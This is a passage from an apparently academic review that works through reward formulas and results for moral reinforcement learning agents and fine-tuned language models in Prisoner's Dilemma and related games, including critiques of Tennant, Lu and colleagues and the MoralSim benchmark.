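Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5, close to the highest payoffs in their games, and β to 0.5. Their utilitarian agent is an altruist with a weight of 1 on the other player's payoff, and their kindness agent has the same utility as a player in the double game whose social coefficient is 1.

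The next table gives the rewards in their Prisoner's Dilemma, where T, R, P and S are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The agent's own move is listed first. The deontological agent is missing because its reward depends on the previous round.

| Agent | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

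### Results by pairing

Tennant and colleagues paired the six types of agent in every combination, including each type with itself, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, and they repeated this 100 times with different random seeds. Agents saw only the two moves of the previous round. They had a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, and their estimates started at 0. Their probability of acting at random fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the 10,000 rounds.

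The table shows how often each outcome occurred at the end of training. "Cooperative agents" are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents, whose results were almost the same.

| Outcome | Prisoner's Dilemma | Volunteer's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative agents both cooperate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selfish agent exploits a cooperative agent | 100% | 56–57% | up to 43% |
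| Selfish and cooperative agents both cooperate | 0% | over 40% | over 55% |
| Selfish and equality agents both cooperate | 0% | 34% | 45% |
| Two selfish agents both defect | 100% | at most 25% | 36% |
| Two equality agents both defect | 50% | 40% | 48% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equality agent and the selfish agent always ended up defecting on each other. The equality agent also exploited the cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs.

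### Why the selfish agent exploits the others

Most of these outcomes follow from the reward formulas, although Tennant and colleagues do not derive them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the utilitarian agent 1 more than defecting and the kindness agent 5 more, whatever the other player does. The mixed agent gains 0.8 by cooperating with a cooperator and 0.2 with a defector. Cooperation is therefore dominant for all three agents, and they have no reason to respond to what the selfish agent does. The selfish agent gets 4 points per round by defecting against them and would get 3 by cooperating. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would do better to cooperate with a partner that punished defection, but these partners never do.

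Longer training would not help the exploited agents, because their own rewards make being exploited the best available outcome. A utilitarian agent facing a defector gets a reward of 5 by cooperating and would get 4 by defecting.

### What the deontological agent does after a defection

The deontological agent needs a different explanation, because its reward gives it no reason to cooperate with a defector. After the other player defects, the agent receives 0 for either action. Whichever it chooses, it can avoid every later penalty by cooperating whenever the other player has just cooperated, so the best total it can expect is 0.

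The tie lasts throughout training. An update for cooperating changes the estimate by 0.01 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0, so it stays at its starting value of 0. The estimate for defecting after the other player has defected also stays at 0. Only the estimates for defecting after the other player has cooperated ever fall below 0. When the other player has just defected, the agent's two options therefore have equal estimates, and its action depends on how the program breaks ties.

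The tie-breaking rule also determines whether a selfish player gains by exploiting the agent. The table gives the discounted points such a player would earn against each version of the agent, starting after a round of mutual cooperation.

| Ties go to | The agent's behaviour | Selfish player always cooperates | Selfish player always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Always cooperates | 30 | 40 |
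| Either action at random | Cooperates after cooperation, and half the time after defection | 30 | 31 |
| Defection | Tit for Tat | 30 | 22 |

If the program broke ties in favour of defection, the deontological agent would play Tit for Tat and a selfish player would do best by cooperating.

The reported results are hard to reconcile with a single tie-breaking rule. Exploitation in 100% of runs requires that ties go to cooperation. In an appendix, however, Tennant and colleagues write that the deontological agent "plays randomly" against a program that always defects, and half of those runs end in mutual defection, as random tie-breaking would produce. The main text doesn't give a tie-breaking rule, but the published code should show whether the two experiments handled ties differently. In many programming languages, the standard function for finding the largest value in a list returns the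 first one if several are tied, so whether the agent is exploitable may depend on the order in which the programmer lists the actions. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence that following a rule of conditional cooperation leaves an agent open to exploitation.

### Equality and slow learning

The equality agent gets 1 when both players do the same thing and 0.4 when they don't. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns the agent 0.6 × (2p − 1) more on average than defecting, so it does best by matching whatever the other is more likely to do. This explains why it defects against the selfish agent. Two equality agents get the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

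Tennant and colleagues attribute the equality agent's defections to slow learning and write that with longer training it cooperates fully, like the other moral agents. This explanation is consistent with its exploitation of cooperative agents, which earns it 0.4 per round when cooperating would earn it 1. In a test of 50,000 rounds, they report that it cooperates fully with the utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents. But slow learning does not explain why two equality agents defect on each other. Each already receives the highest possible reward, so neither could learn to earn more by changing.

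The slow learning probably has two causes. First, the other player acts almost at random early in training, so an equality agent gets 0.7 on average from either action. A utilitarian agent gets 5.5 on average from cooperating and 4.5 from defecting, so it has a clear signal from the start. Second, every equality reward is positive, while all estimates start at 0 and each update corrects only 1% of the error. An action the agent happens to favour early receives more updates, so its estimate rises faster even if the other action would eventually be worth more.

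The same problem may affect the selfish agent in the other two games. Against a random player, it earns 3 points on average whether it cooperates or defects, in both the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Against a player that always cooperates, a fully trained selfish agent would always defect in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 4, and always cooperate in the Stag Hunt, where those payoffs are reversed. Instead, it exploited cooperative agents in 57% of runs in the Volunteer's Dilemma and up to 43% in the Stag Hunt, which is not far from chance. Tennant and colleagues attribute this difference to the selfish agent's greed and fear, but those motives should produce a much larger difference. Much of the selfish agent's cooperation in the Volunteer's Dilemma may therefore come from unfinished learning.

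### How large a moral reward must be

Tennant and colleagues chose ξ = 5 to give agents a strong signal, but the size of ξ makes no difference to an agent that receives no other reward. Doubling ξ doubles all the agent's estimates and leaves their order unchanged. The size matters when a designer adds the moral reward to the points, because the agent may then give up some moral reward for more points.

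Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to find a sufficient size. They consider a single agent in a finite environment and keep three kinds of reward separate. R₀ is the agent's own reward, R_N is a penalty for breaking norms, and R_E is a reward for praiseworthy acts. A policy, which specifies what the agent does in each state, is ethical if it achieves the best possible long-run total for both R_N and R_E. An ethical-optimal policy earns the most R₀ among the ethical ones. The agent learns from the combined reward

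R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E),

and the designer needs a weight w large enough that only ethical-optimal policies maximise it.

Such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy exists. For any unethical policy, some weight is high enough to make it worse than an ethical one. The agent has a finite number of policies that don't randomise, so the designer can take the highest weight needed for any of the unethical ones. The algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues finds a weight by first computing the policies that are best for some value of w. It then picks out the ethical-optimal ones and solves for a w at which they score higher than the rest from every state. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the aim as choosing a weight that interferes with learning as little as possible.

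The method is easy to apply to Tennant and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that cooperating is the praiseworthy act, worth 1 unit of R_E, and that the other player always cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating earns 30 points and 10 units of moral reward, while always defecting earns 40 points and none. The agent prefers to cooperate when

30 + 10w > 40, that is, when w > 1.

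Against a player who reacts to the agent's last move, the answer changes. In this game, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Let k be the amount by which the agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates in the next round. Cooperating then costs 1 point now and brings back 0.9 × 2k = 1.8k in discounted points, so the moral reward must satisfy

w > 1 − 1.8k.

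| Other player | k | Moral reward needed for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last move | 1 | None |
| Always cooperates or always defects | 0 | More than 1 |
| Does the opposite of the agent's last move | −1 | More than 2.8 |

A designer who knows only that the other player reacts to the last move would therefore need a reward above 2.8. The reward might have to be even higher if the other player remembers earlier moves too.

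As with Q-learning, the guarantee no longer applies if the other player is learning too. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) extend the method to several agents for games in which only some of them need to act, as when one passer-by rescues a drowning person. They look for policies that are best whatever the other agents do, so that each agent can learn independently. In their test, agents with unequal abilities gathered apples and learned when to donate to a shared box and when to take from it, so that all of them survived.

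### Adding a rule to self-interest

Combining a moral reward with the points also lets the deontological agent pursue points when its rule doesn't apply. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) proves a version of the guarantee with a single ethical reward function, which suits an agent with only one rule. Suppose an agent receives its points but loses w whenever it defects on someone who has just cooperated. If w is above 1, it cooperates with a player who always cooperates. Against a player who always defects, the rule never applies, so the agent defects and gets 2 points per round instead of the 1 it would get by cooperating.

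The points therefore decide the agent's choice when the moral reward is the same either way. A selfish player who learned how this agent responds would do better by cooperating with it. Tennant and colleagues suggest studying whether mixing selfish and moral rewards makes agents more robust, and the calculation suggests that it would for this rule. The mixture would not help the kindness agent, because a bonus large enough to make that agent cooperate with everyone makes it exploitable again.

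### Values that conflict

No weight can guarantee ethical behaviour if no policy satisfies all the ethical requirements, and the mixed agent can be in this position. When it cooperates with a steady defector, it gains 1 − β in kindness reward but loses 0.6β in equality reward, so it cooperates only if β is below 0.625. The equal weights that Tennant and colleagues used are below this limit, which explains why the mixed agent behaved like the kindness agent and was no better protected. They found that only very high values of β made it more defensive, which is compatible with the calculation because the limit is higher while the other player still cooperates some of the time.

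In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) rank several values by priority. In one test, the values were safety, comfort and achievement (the agent's own objective), and the agent's behaviour depended on how the values were ranked.

Weighting the rewards can also fail to find a compromise between values. Suppose one policy earns 10 points and no moral reward, a second earns 4 of each, and a third earns no points and 10 in moral reward. No weight makes the second policy the best, because one of the others always has a higher weighted sum. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states the general result that trying every weight finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of what is achievable. Ethical policies,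 as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define them, avoid this problem because they achieve the highest possible moral reward and so always lie on that boundary.

Weighted sums of averages also ignore how violations are distributed across games. An agent that breaks a rule ten times in one game out of ten gets the same reward as one that breaks it once in every game, if they score the same points. A designer who considers the first agent's behavior much worse needs a reward that isn't a simple sum.

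### Using values to judge the rules of a game

Values can also be used to evaluate a game rather than to motivate its players, who may have any goals. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2020) treat a value as a preference over states of the world, expressed as a number from −1 to 1. A norm is a rule that a designer imposes on the players, such as a tax or a ban, and its alignment with a value is the average preference over everything that happens under it.

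Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, played for 10 rounds. For equality, the preference after each round is

1 − 2 × (difference in total wealth) / (sum of total wealth).

For personal gain, it is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, according to which of the four payoffs the player has just received.

A fine shows how this differs from a moral reward. In this game, defecting always earns a player 3 more than cooperating, so a fine above 3 for defecting would make selfish players cooperate. Alignment with personal gain would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 for both players, but alignment with equality would stay at 1, because two defectors are as equal as two cooperators. A designer who valued only equality would therefore see no improvement. Tennant and colleagues' equality agents defect on each other for the same reason, and like them, the designer needs to value something besides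 equality.

Montes and Sierra leave such norms to future work and study how alignment depends on the players' strategies. They define an alignment equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in which each player's alignment replaces their payoff. This brings the two approaches closer together by treating the players as if they were trying to maximise the value. If both players cooperate at random with fixed probabilities, any pair of equal probabilities is an equilibrium when the value is equality. When the value is personal gain, the only equilibrium is for both to defect every time. If one player values gain and the other equality, both again defect, because the second does best by matching the first.

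Montes and Sierra also let one player choose among Tit for Tat and two other strategies, each of which starts with a random move and then responds to the previous round. They report a single equilibrium for equality, in which both players cooperate. By their definition, however, mutual defection also seems to be an equilibrium. If one player always defects, no strategy available to the other serves equality better than "mostly defect", and the best response to "mostly defect" is to always defect. Alignment is about 0.74 in the cooperative equilibrium and 0.65 in the other. Both figures are below 1 because the random first move may put one player ahead by 9. This lead shrinks faster as a share of total wealth when both players earn 6 per round than when they earn 3.

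### Whether the rewards represent ethical theories

A critic could say that these rewards caricature the theories they are named after. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement "very simplified forms of ethical systems" and present a method as their main contribution. Readers may still draw conclusions about the theories from the results, such as that utilitarians and deontologists are cooperative but easy to exploit.

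The deontological reward is the least accurately named. Nothing in its formula corresponds to Kant's test. It is based on the norm of conditional cooperation, which usually includes withholding cooperation from defectors, but the reward covers only the duty towards cooperators. An agent that minimises a discounted sum of penalties would also break a rule once to avoid breaking it twice soon afterwards, which many deontologists would reject. This problem doesn't arise in these games, because the agent can always follow the rule.

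The formula for the kindness reward has little to do with the moral theory it is meant to represent. It gives 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A reward based on a duty never to defect would give 0 for cooperating and −5 for defecting. The second reward is always 5 points lower than the first, so the same policies are best under both, and a fully trained agent would behave identically whether its designer called the reward a virtue or a duty. Tennant and colleagues partly recognise this by classifying kindness as an internal norm. But virtue ethics also concerns motives and judging what a situation requires, and a fixed bonus for one action represents neither.

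The games are also too simple to distinguish the theories. All four cooperative agents cooperated with one another in every run, so the utilitarian agents achieved no more total welfare than the deontological or kindness agents. Raising T from 4 to 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would reveal more about how the rewards differ. The two players' points would then add up to 7 when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate, so a utilitarian agent would do best to defect against a cooperator. The deontological agent would lose 5 for doing so, and the kindness agent would always cooperate.

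Simplifying a moral theory into a formula makes it possible to work out exactly what an agent will do and to find gaps that a verbal description would hide, such as the missing response to defectors. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) has since studied populations of agents with different moral rewards, and researchers have used similar rewards to train language models. But the results apply to the specific formulas used, and a different formula for the same theory could reverse them.

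Moral rewards are also common outside these games. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, finds that researchers usually add ethics as an extra reward or penalty, and calls for more attention to how they represent it. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes keeping separate rewards for separate values so that the trade-offs between them stay visible. Separate rewards would make a conflict like the mixed agent's easier to notice, though someone would still have to decide how to resolve it.

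## Training language models to play by a moral utility

Most of the agents in the previous section began with no knowledge and received only the last two moves as input. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue any text it is given, can also take the rules in words as input, and its training text probably included the Prisoner's Dilemma. Researchers can give such a model an explicit moral utility by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower task. One group rewarded a model's moves according to an ethical formula. Another worked out the best strategies for a moral utility and trained a model to reproduce them.

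A fine-tuned model that cooperates may have learned the utility, or only a habit such as choosing the first option in the table. Both produce the same behaviour in the training game. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing the payoffs until the utility favours a different action and checking whether the model switches. Relabelling the actions should make no difference to a model that has learned the utility, because the payoffs stay the same. A new game tests whether the model can work out an answer it was not trained on.

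### Rewarding each move

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Each prompt contained a payoff table (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the previous round's moves, and a request to choose one of two actions. The researchers left out the game's name and called cooperating "action1" and defecting "action2" so that the model could not repeat what it had read about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

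The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each of four rewards. The first was the model's own points. The second and third were the utilitarian and deontological rewards they had used for Q-learning agents, with the deontological penalty now set to 3. The fourth combined the model's own points with this penalty. The model received a penalty of 6 for any answer other than the two labels.

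Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In each one, the model played a few rounds against Tit for Tat or another learning model. The proximal policy optimisation algorithm then made the better-rewarded answers more likely, while a penalty kept the model close to its original version. The table shows what the models learned to do against Tit for Tat.

| Reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Own points | Defects |
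| Utilitarian | Cooperates |
| Deontological | Almost never defects on a cooperator, and mostly cooperates otherwise |
| Own points and deontological | Avoids defecting on a cooperator, and cooperates about half the time overall |

The selfish model's defection is surprising because, with these payoffs, a selfish player facing Tit for Tat does better by cooperating if the probability of another round is above 1/3. It suggests that the training credited each answer only with the reward from its own round and ignored later retaliation. This would also explain the result with the combined reward. Since the penalty of 3 exceeds the 1 point gained by defecting, the best policy for a single round is to copy the other player's last move.

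Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model could unlearn selfishness by rewarding some copies for their own points for 500 episodes and then giving them a moral reward for another 500. These copies became more cooperative, though less so than copies that had received the moral reward throughout. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

### What carried over to other games

The researchers then tested the models in five games against a player that moved at random, using the new labels "action3" and "action4". The utilitarian model almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs and the other player's last move. To show when a utilitarian should cooperate, the next table gives the average total of both players' points for each action against a random player, calculated from the payoffs in the paper.

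| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Only the last game can distinguish a utilitarian from a model that always cooperates. In Defective Coordination, both players get 4 if both choose the action labelled as defecting, 1 if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian model still cooperated, so it had carried over the action from training rather than the aim of maximising the total. Tennant and colleagues suggest that it had learned a bias towards cooperation because cooperating was always best in its training game.

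The deontological model almost never broke its rule in any of the games, but this is weak evidence that it had learned the rule. The rule ignores payoffs, so changing the payoffs cannot test whether the model learned it, and a model that always cooperates never breaks it. The utilitarian model scored just as well on the deontological measure. As with the Q-learning agents, the reward did not specify what to do after the opponent defected. The deontological model mostly cooperated then during training and mostly defected in the tests.

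The models behaved much the same when the researchers gave the actions new labels. But when the researchers swapped the original labels, so that "action2" meant cooperating, the models kept choosing the label they had learned, which showed more directly that they had formed habits. As a result, the selfish model appeared moral and the moral models appeared worse. Reversing either the rows or the columns of the payoff table made little difference, but reversing both made the selfish models more cooperative than the moral ones.

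In another test, the researchers removed the payoffs and told the models only that they were playing a game and had to choose "action3" or "action4". The deontological model usually chose "action3", although neither action had any moral meaning there. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have learned to choose the lower number.

The results were better when only the wording changed. The models chose similarly when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences. When it described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, with no numbers, their choices were closer to random but still favored what they were trained to choose.

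An and Du (2025) argue in *MoralReason* that these test games are too similar to the training game to show that a model has generalised a moral framework. They instead trained a 4-billion-parameter model on moral dilemmas described in text, rewarding both its choices and its reasoning. On new dilemmas, its choices moved strongly towards utilitarian or deontological answers, depending on the training. However, these dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled which answer each theory favoured. Because the dilemmas had no payoffs, there was also no formula for checking the answers.

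### Training on solved games

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on solved examples instead of rewards. They used a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. A strategy specifies whether to cooperate when moving first, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. Below, 1 stands for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

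The researchers made one model selfish and the other a homo moralis with k = 0.5, which gives equal weight to self-interest and universalising. Each model learned from 400 examples with different payoffs. For these examples, the researchers assumed that others cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after the other player cooperated and 11% after the other player defected.

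One of the examples for the selfish model has T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. Defecting is better for a selfish second player, who gets 90 instead of 81 after cooperation and 38 instead of 34 after defection. A first player expects

- 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 from cooperating, and
- 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7 from defecting.

The selfish solution is therefore 1, 0, 0. With the same payoffs, homo moralis would play 1, 1, 0, because two players who both use that strategy get 81 each. The training text included such calculations as well as the answer, so training covered the reasoning too. Lu and colleagues also chose most of the examples so that an altruist or an inequity-averse player would answer differently.

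### The models' estimated preferences

To measure the effect, Lu and colleagues had each model play the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, with six sets of payoffs per game. They then estimated which weights on envy, guilt and universalising best explained each model's choices across all three games.

| Model | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Universalising (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
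| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Selfish model | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral model | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Target for the selfish model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target for the moral model | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The moral model's weight on universalising came close to its target, but much of the original model's estimated guilt remained. The selfish model's estimated guilt fell, but its weight on universalising moved in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues treat these estimates as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that they describe what happens inside the models.

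One set of payoffs gives better evidence that the moral model learned its utility. With T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, two players get a total of 90 if both cooperate and 100 if one exploits the other. Since each player is equally likely to move first, homo moralis prefers a strategy that leads to exploitation when both players use it. The strategies 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1 do this almost equally well. The second looks perverse, since the player defects when moving first and, when moving second, cooperates only if the other player defected.

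With these payoffs, the moral model cooperated with cooperators in only 32% of sessions, compared with 100% for the other five sets of payoffs. When the researchers removed the description of the agent's identity from the prompt, the model played 0, 0, 1 in every session, which a habit of cooperating could not produce.

The moral model's choices also followed its utility in the trust game, which was not part of its training. In this game, the first player can invest money with the second, who either shares the proceeds equally, leaving each with R, or keeps most of them, leaving themselves T and the first player S. When R is 50 and T + S is 100, sharing brings no more on average than keeping if everyone does the same, so homo moralis keeps most of the proceeds. Without the identity description, the moral model shared in 0% of sessions under one set of payoffs with R = 50 and 16% under the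 other, and it always shared when R was 60 or 70.

### Mismatches between beliefs and actions

The selfish model was less consistent. It always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn it more. In a game with payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, it expected the other player to cooperate 49% of the time if it cooperated and 46% if it defected. Given these beliefs, it could expect about 32 points from cooperating and 52 from defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that it had seen too many training examples in which cooperating first was the selfish solution. If so, it had learned to cooperate first out of habit rather than by applying the utility the examples were chosen to teach.

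It also did poorly in the two new games. A selfish second player in the trust game should never share, but the model shared in 55% of sessions. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and each gets only about 10 if the other rejects the proposal. A selfish player should accept 15 points, but the model always refused. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, came closer to the selfish utility without any fine-tuning, since they almost never shared and always accepted.

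The moral model had a similar problem in the ultimatum game. According to Lu and colleagues, homo moralis accepts any offer, but the model accepted only 49% of unequal offers, compared with 92% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that describing the agent's identity affects the models' choices, although they conclude that it has little effect. Without this description, the selfish model's rate of sharing in the trust game fell from 55% to 9%, close to what its utility requires, and the moral model's acceptance rate in the ultimatum game rose from 49% to 86%. The training examples seem to have taught the models more than the main results suggest, and part of the inconsistency may come from the prompt.

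Prompting alone did not have the same effect as fine-tuning. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o to act in its own interest, it still cooperated with every cooperator in the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Self-driving cars and prices

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on two problems unlike those in the models' training. The first was the Moral Machine dilemma, in which a self-driving car must sacrifice either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. Every model, including GPT-4o without fine-tuning, answered that the car should save more lives, so we cannot tell from this question what the fine-tuning changed.

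The researchers then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to buy each kind of car if they were riding in it with someone else.

| Model | Car that saves the most lives: with family, with coworker | Car that protects passengers: with family, with coworker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 66, 71 | 14, 21 |
| Selfish model | 20, 88 | 0, 1 |
| Moral model | 66, 67 | 7, 2 |

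Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish model's reluctance to buy the first car when a family member is on board as self-interest. But a buyer who cares only about their own payoff should want the car that protects its passengers, since the buyer is one of them, and the model's answers showed almost no interest in that car. Such a buyer also shouldn't care whether the other passenger is a relative or a coworker. The moral model's answers about the first car were close to those of the original GPT-4o, so they are not clear evidence of a new utility either.

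In the second problem, two firms sold competing products that cost 1 to make, and each set a price in every one of 300 rounds. The single-round Nash equilibrium is a price of 1.47, while the two firms together would earn most at 1.93. One version of the prompt emphasised long-run profit and the other emphasised undercutting the competitor. The table gives the average price over the last 20 rounds for pairs of firms that used the same model.

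| Model | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish model | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral model | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences could reduce collusion and that the low price of 1.44 is consistent with Kantian reasoning. Their utility implies the opposite. It counts only the firm's own profit, and a firm that asks what would happen if both charged the same price finds that a high price is best. If both firms have degree of morality k and charge the same price p, neither gains from a small change in price when

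4(p − 1)(1 − (1 + k)s) = 1,

where s = e^(8−4p) / (2e^(8−4p) + 1) is each firm's share of potential customers. This gives p = 1.47 at k = 0 and p = 1.93 at k = 1. At k = 0.5, the moral model's target, the price is about 1.71. The model charged less than this under both prompts, so its restraint must come from something other than the utility, perhaps from an association between being moral and charging less. A utility that universalises over firms but leaves out their customers would encourage collusion.

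### Moral dilemmas without fine-tuning

These results need a comparison with how language models play when nobody has trained them on a particular moral utility. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, built a test called MoralSim for this purpose. It contains a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pool that grows before the players divide it equally. Each game has a neutral version and three moral ones:

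- Business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly.
- Competing AI companies can gain customers by training on private data.
- Competing manufacturers can save money by harming the environment.

The other player always cooperated or always defected. In half of the set-ups, a player whose earnings fell too low was out of the game. The models received no explicit goal. The table shows how often each model cooperated or, for the public goods game, the average share it contributed.

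| Model | Neutral versions | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the story gave it a moral reason to, and less when low earnings could end the game. Most were more willing to honour a contract with a partner than to protect outsiders, such as users or the environment. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the others.

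They conclude that no model was consistently moral, but the score counts cooperating with a steady defector as moral behaviour, so a model playing Tit for Tat would score only about 50%. This scoring is reasonable when defecting harms outsiders, but less so when the only victim is a partner who keeps breaking the contract.

Changing a few words in the prompts had little effect. Three paraphrases moved the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Larger changes in presentation matter much more. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in MoralSim's neutral versions but 97% of the time when moving first in Lu and colleagues' games. Half of its MoralSim partners always defected, but a model that reciprocated would still have cooperated about half the time. Lu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o cooperated with defectors in 95% of sessions when given the instructions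 written for human participants, but in 2% with a version rewritten for machines.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including several from 2026, in 38 games. The prompts labelled the actions with neutral letters and varied the letters and their order, so a preference for a particular label could not explain the overall results. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2%. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the smaller models also played one another while the larger ones played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination.

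The models also differed in the last of ten rounds, when no one can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. Affonso interprets this as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, but notes that it may just not reason backwards from the last round.

A simpler rule, reciprocating the other player's last move, could explain the 57% as well as a moral utility does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it followed this pattern in the last round too, and about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round 9, it would cooperate 57% of the time in the last round.

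Other experiments also found strong reciprocity. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with exploitative ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. But some models cooperate about as much whether or not they will meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cooperation among people fell by about half when partners changed between rounds, while the largest fall for any model was 5 percentage points.

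Instructions can override these tendencies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) had models produce strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies always cooperated with one another, and its aggressive ones never did. Aggressive strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro still cooperated with one another 41% of the time.

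A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the last. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. The guilt that remained in Lu and colleagues' moral model seems to have come from GPT-4o, so training on the same 400 examples could produce a different player if the starting model rarely cooperated.

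## Whether moral agents survive among selfish ones

In the two-player experiments, an agent that always cooperated could not leave a selfish partner. In a population, it might be able to choose a better partner, or it might mostly meet agents like itself. How well it does then depends on which agents meet and what they can find out about one another beforehand.

### When selfish agents choose their partners

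Partner choice can produce cooperation even without moral rewards. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained selfish Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves and picked a partner, which could not refuse. When the researchers paired the agents at random instead, they soon learned to defect.

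When agents could choose their partners, they first learned to pick recent cooperators and exploit them. But cooperators then played more often, and other agents learned to defect against anyone who had just defected. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents played Tit for Tat.

For part of the training, however, the agents that always cooperated earned the most. An agent that punishes a defector is less likely to be picked next time, because its last move was a defection. Unconditional cooperators benefited from this punishment without becoming less likely to be picked themselves.

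### When moral agents choose their partners

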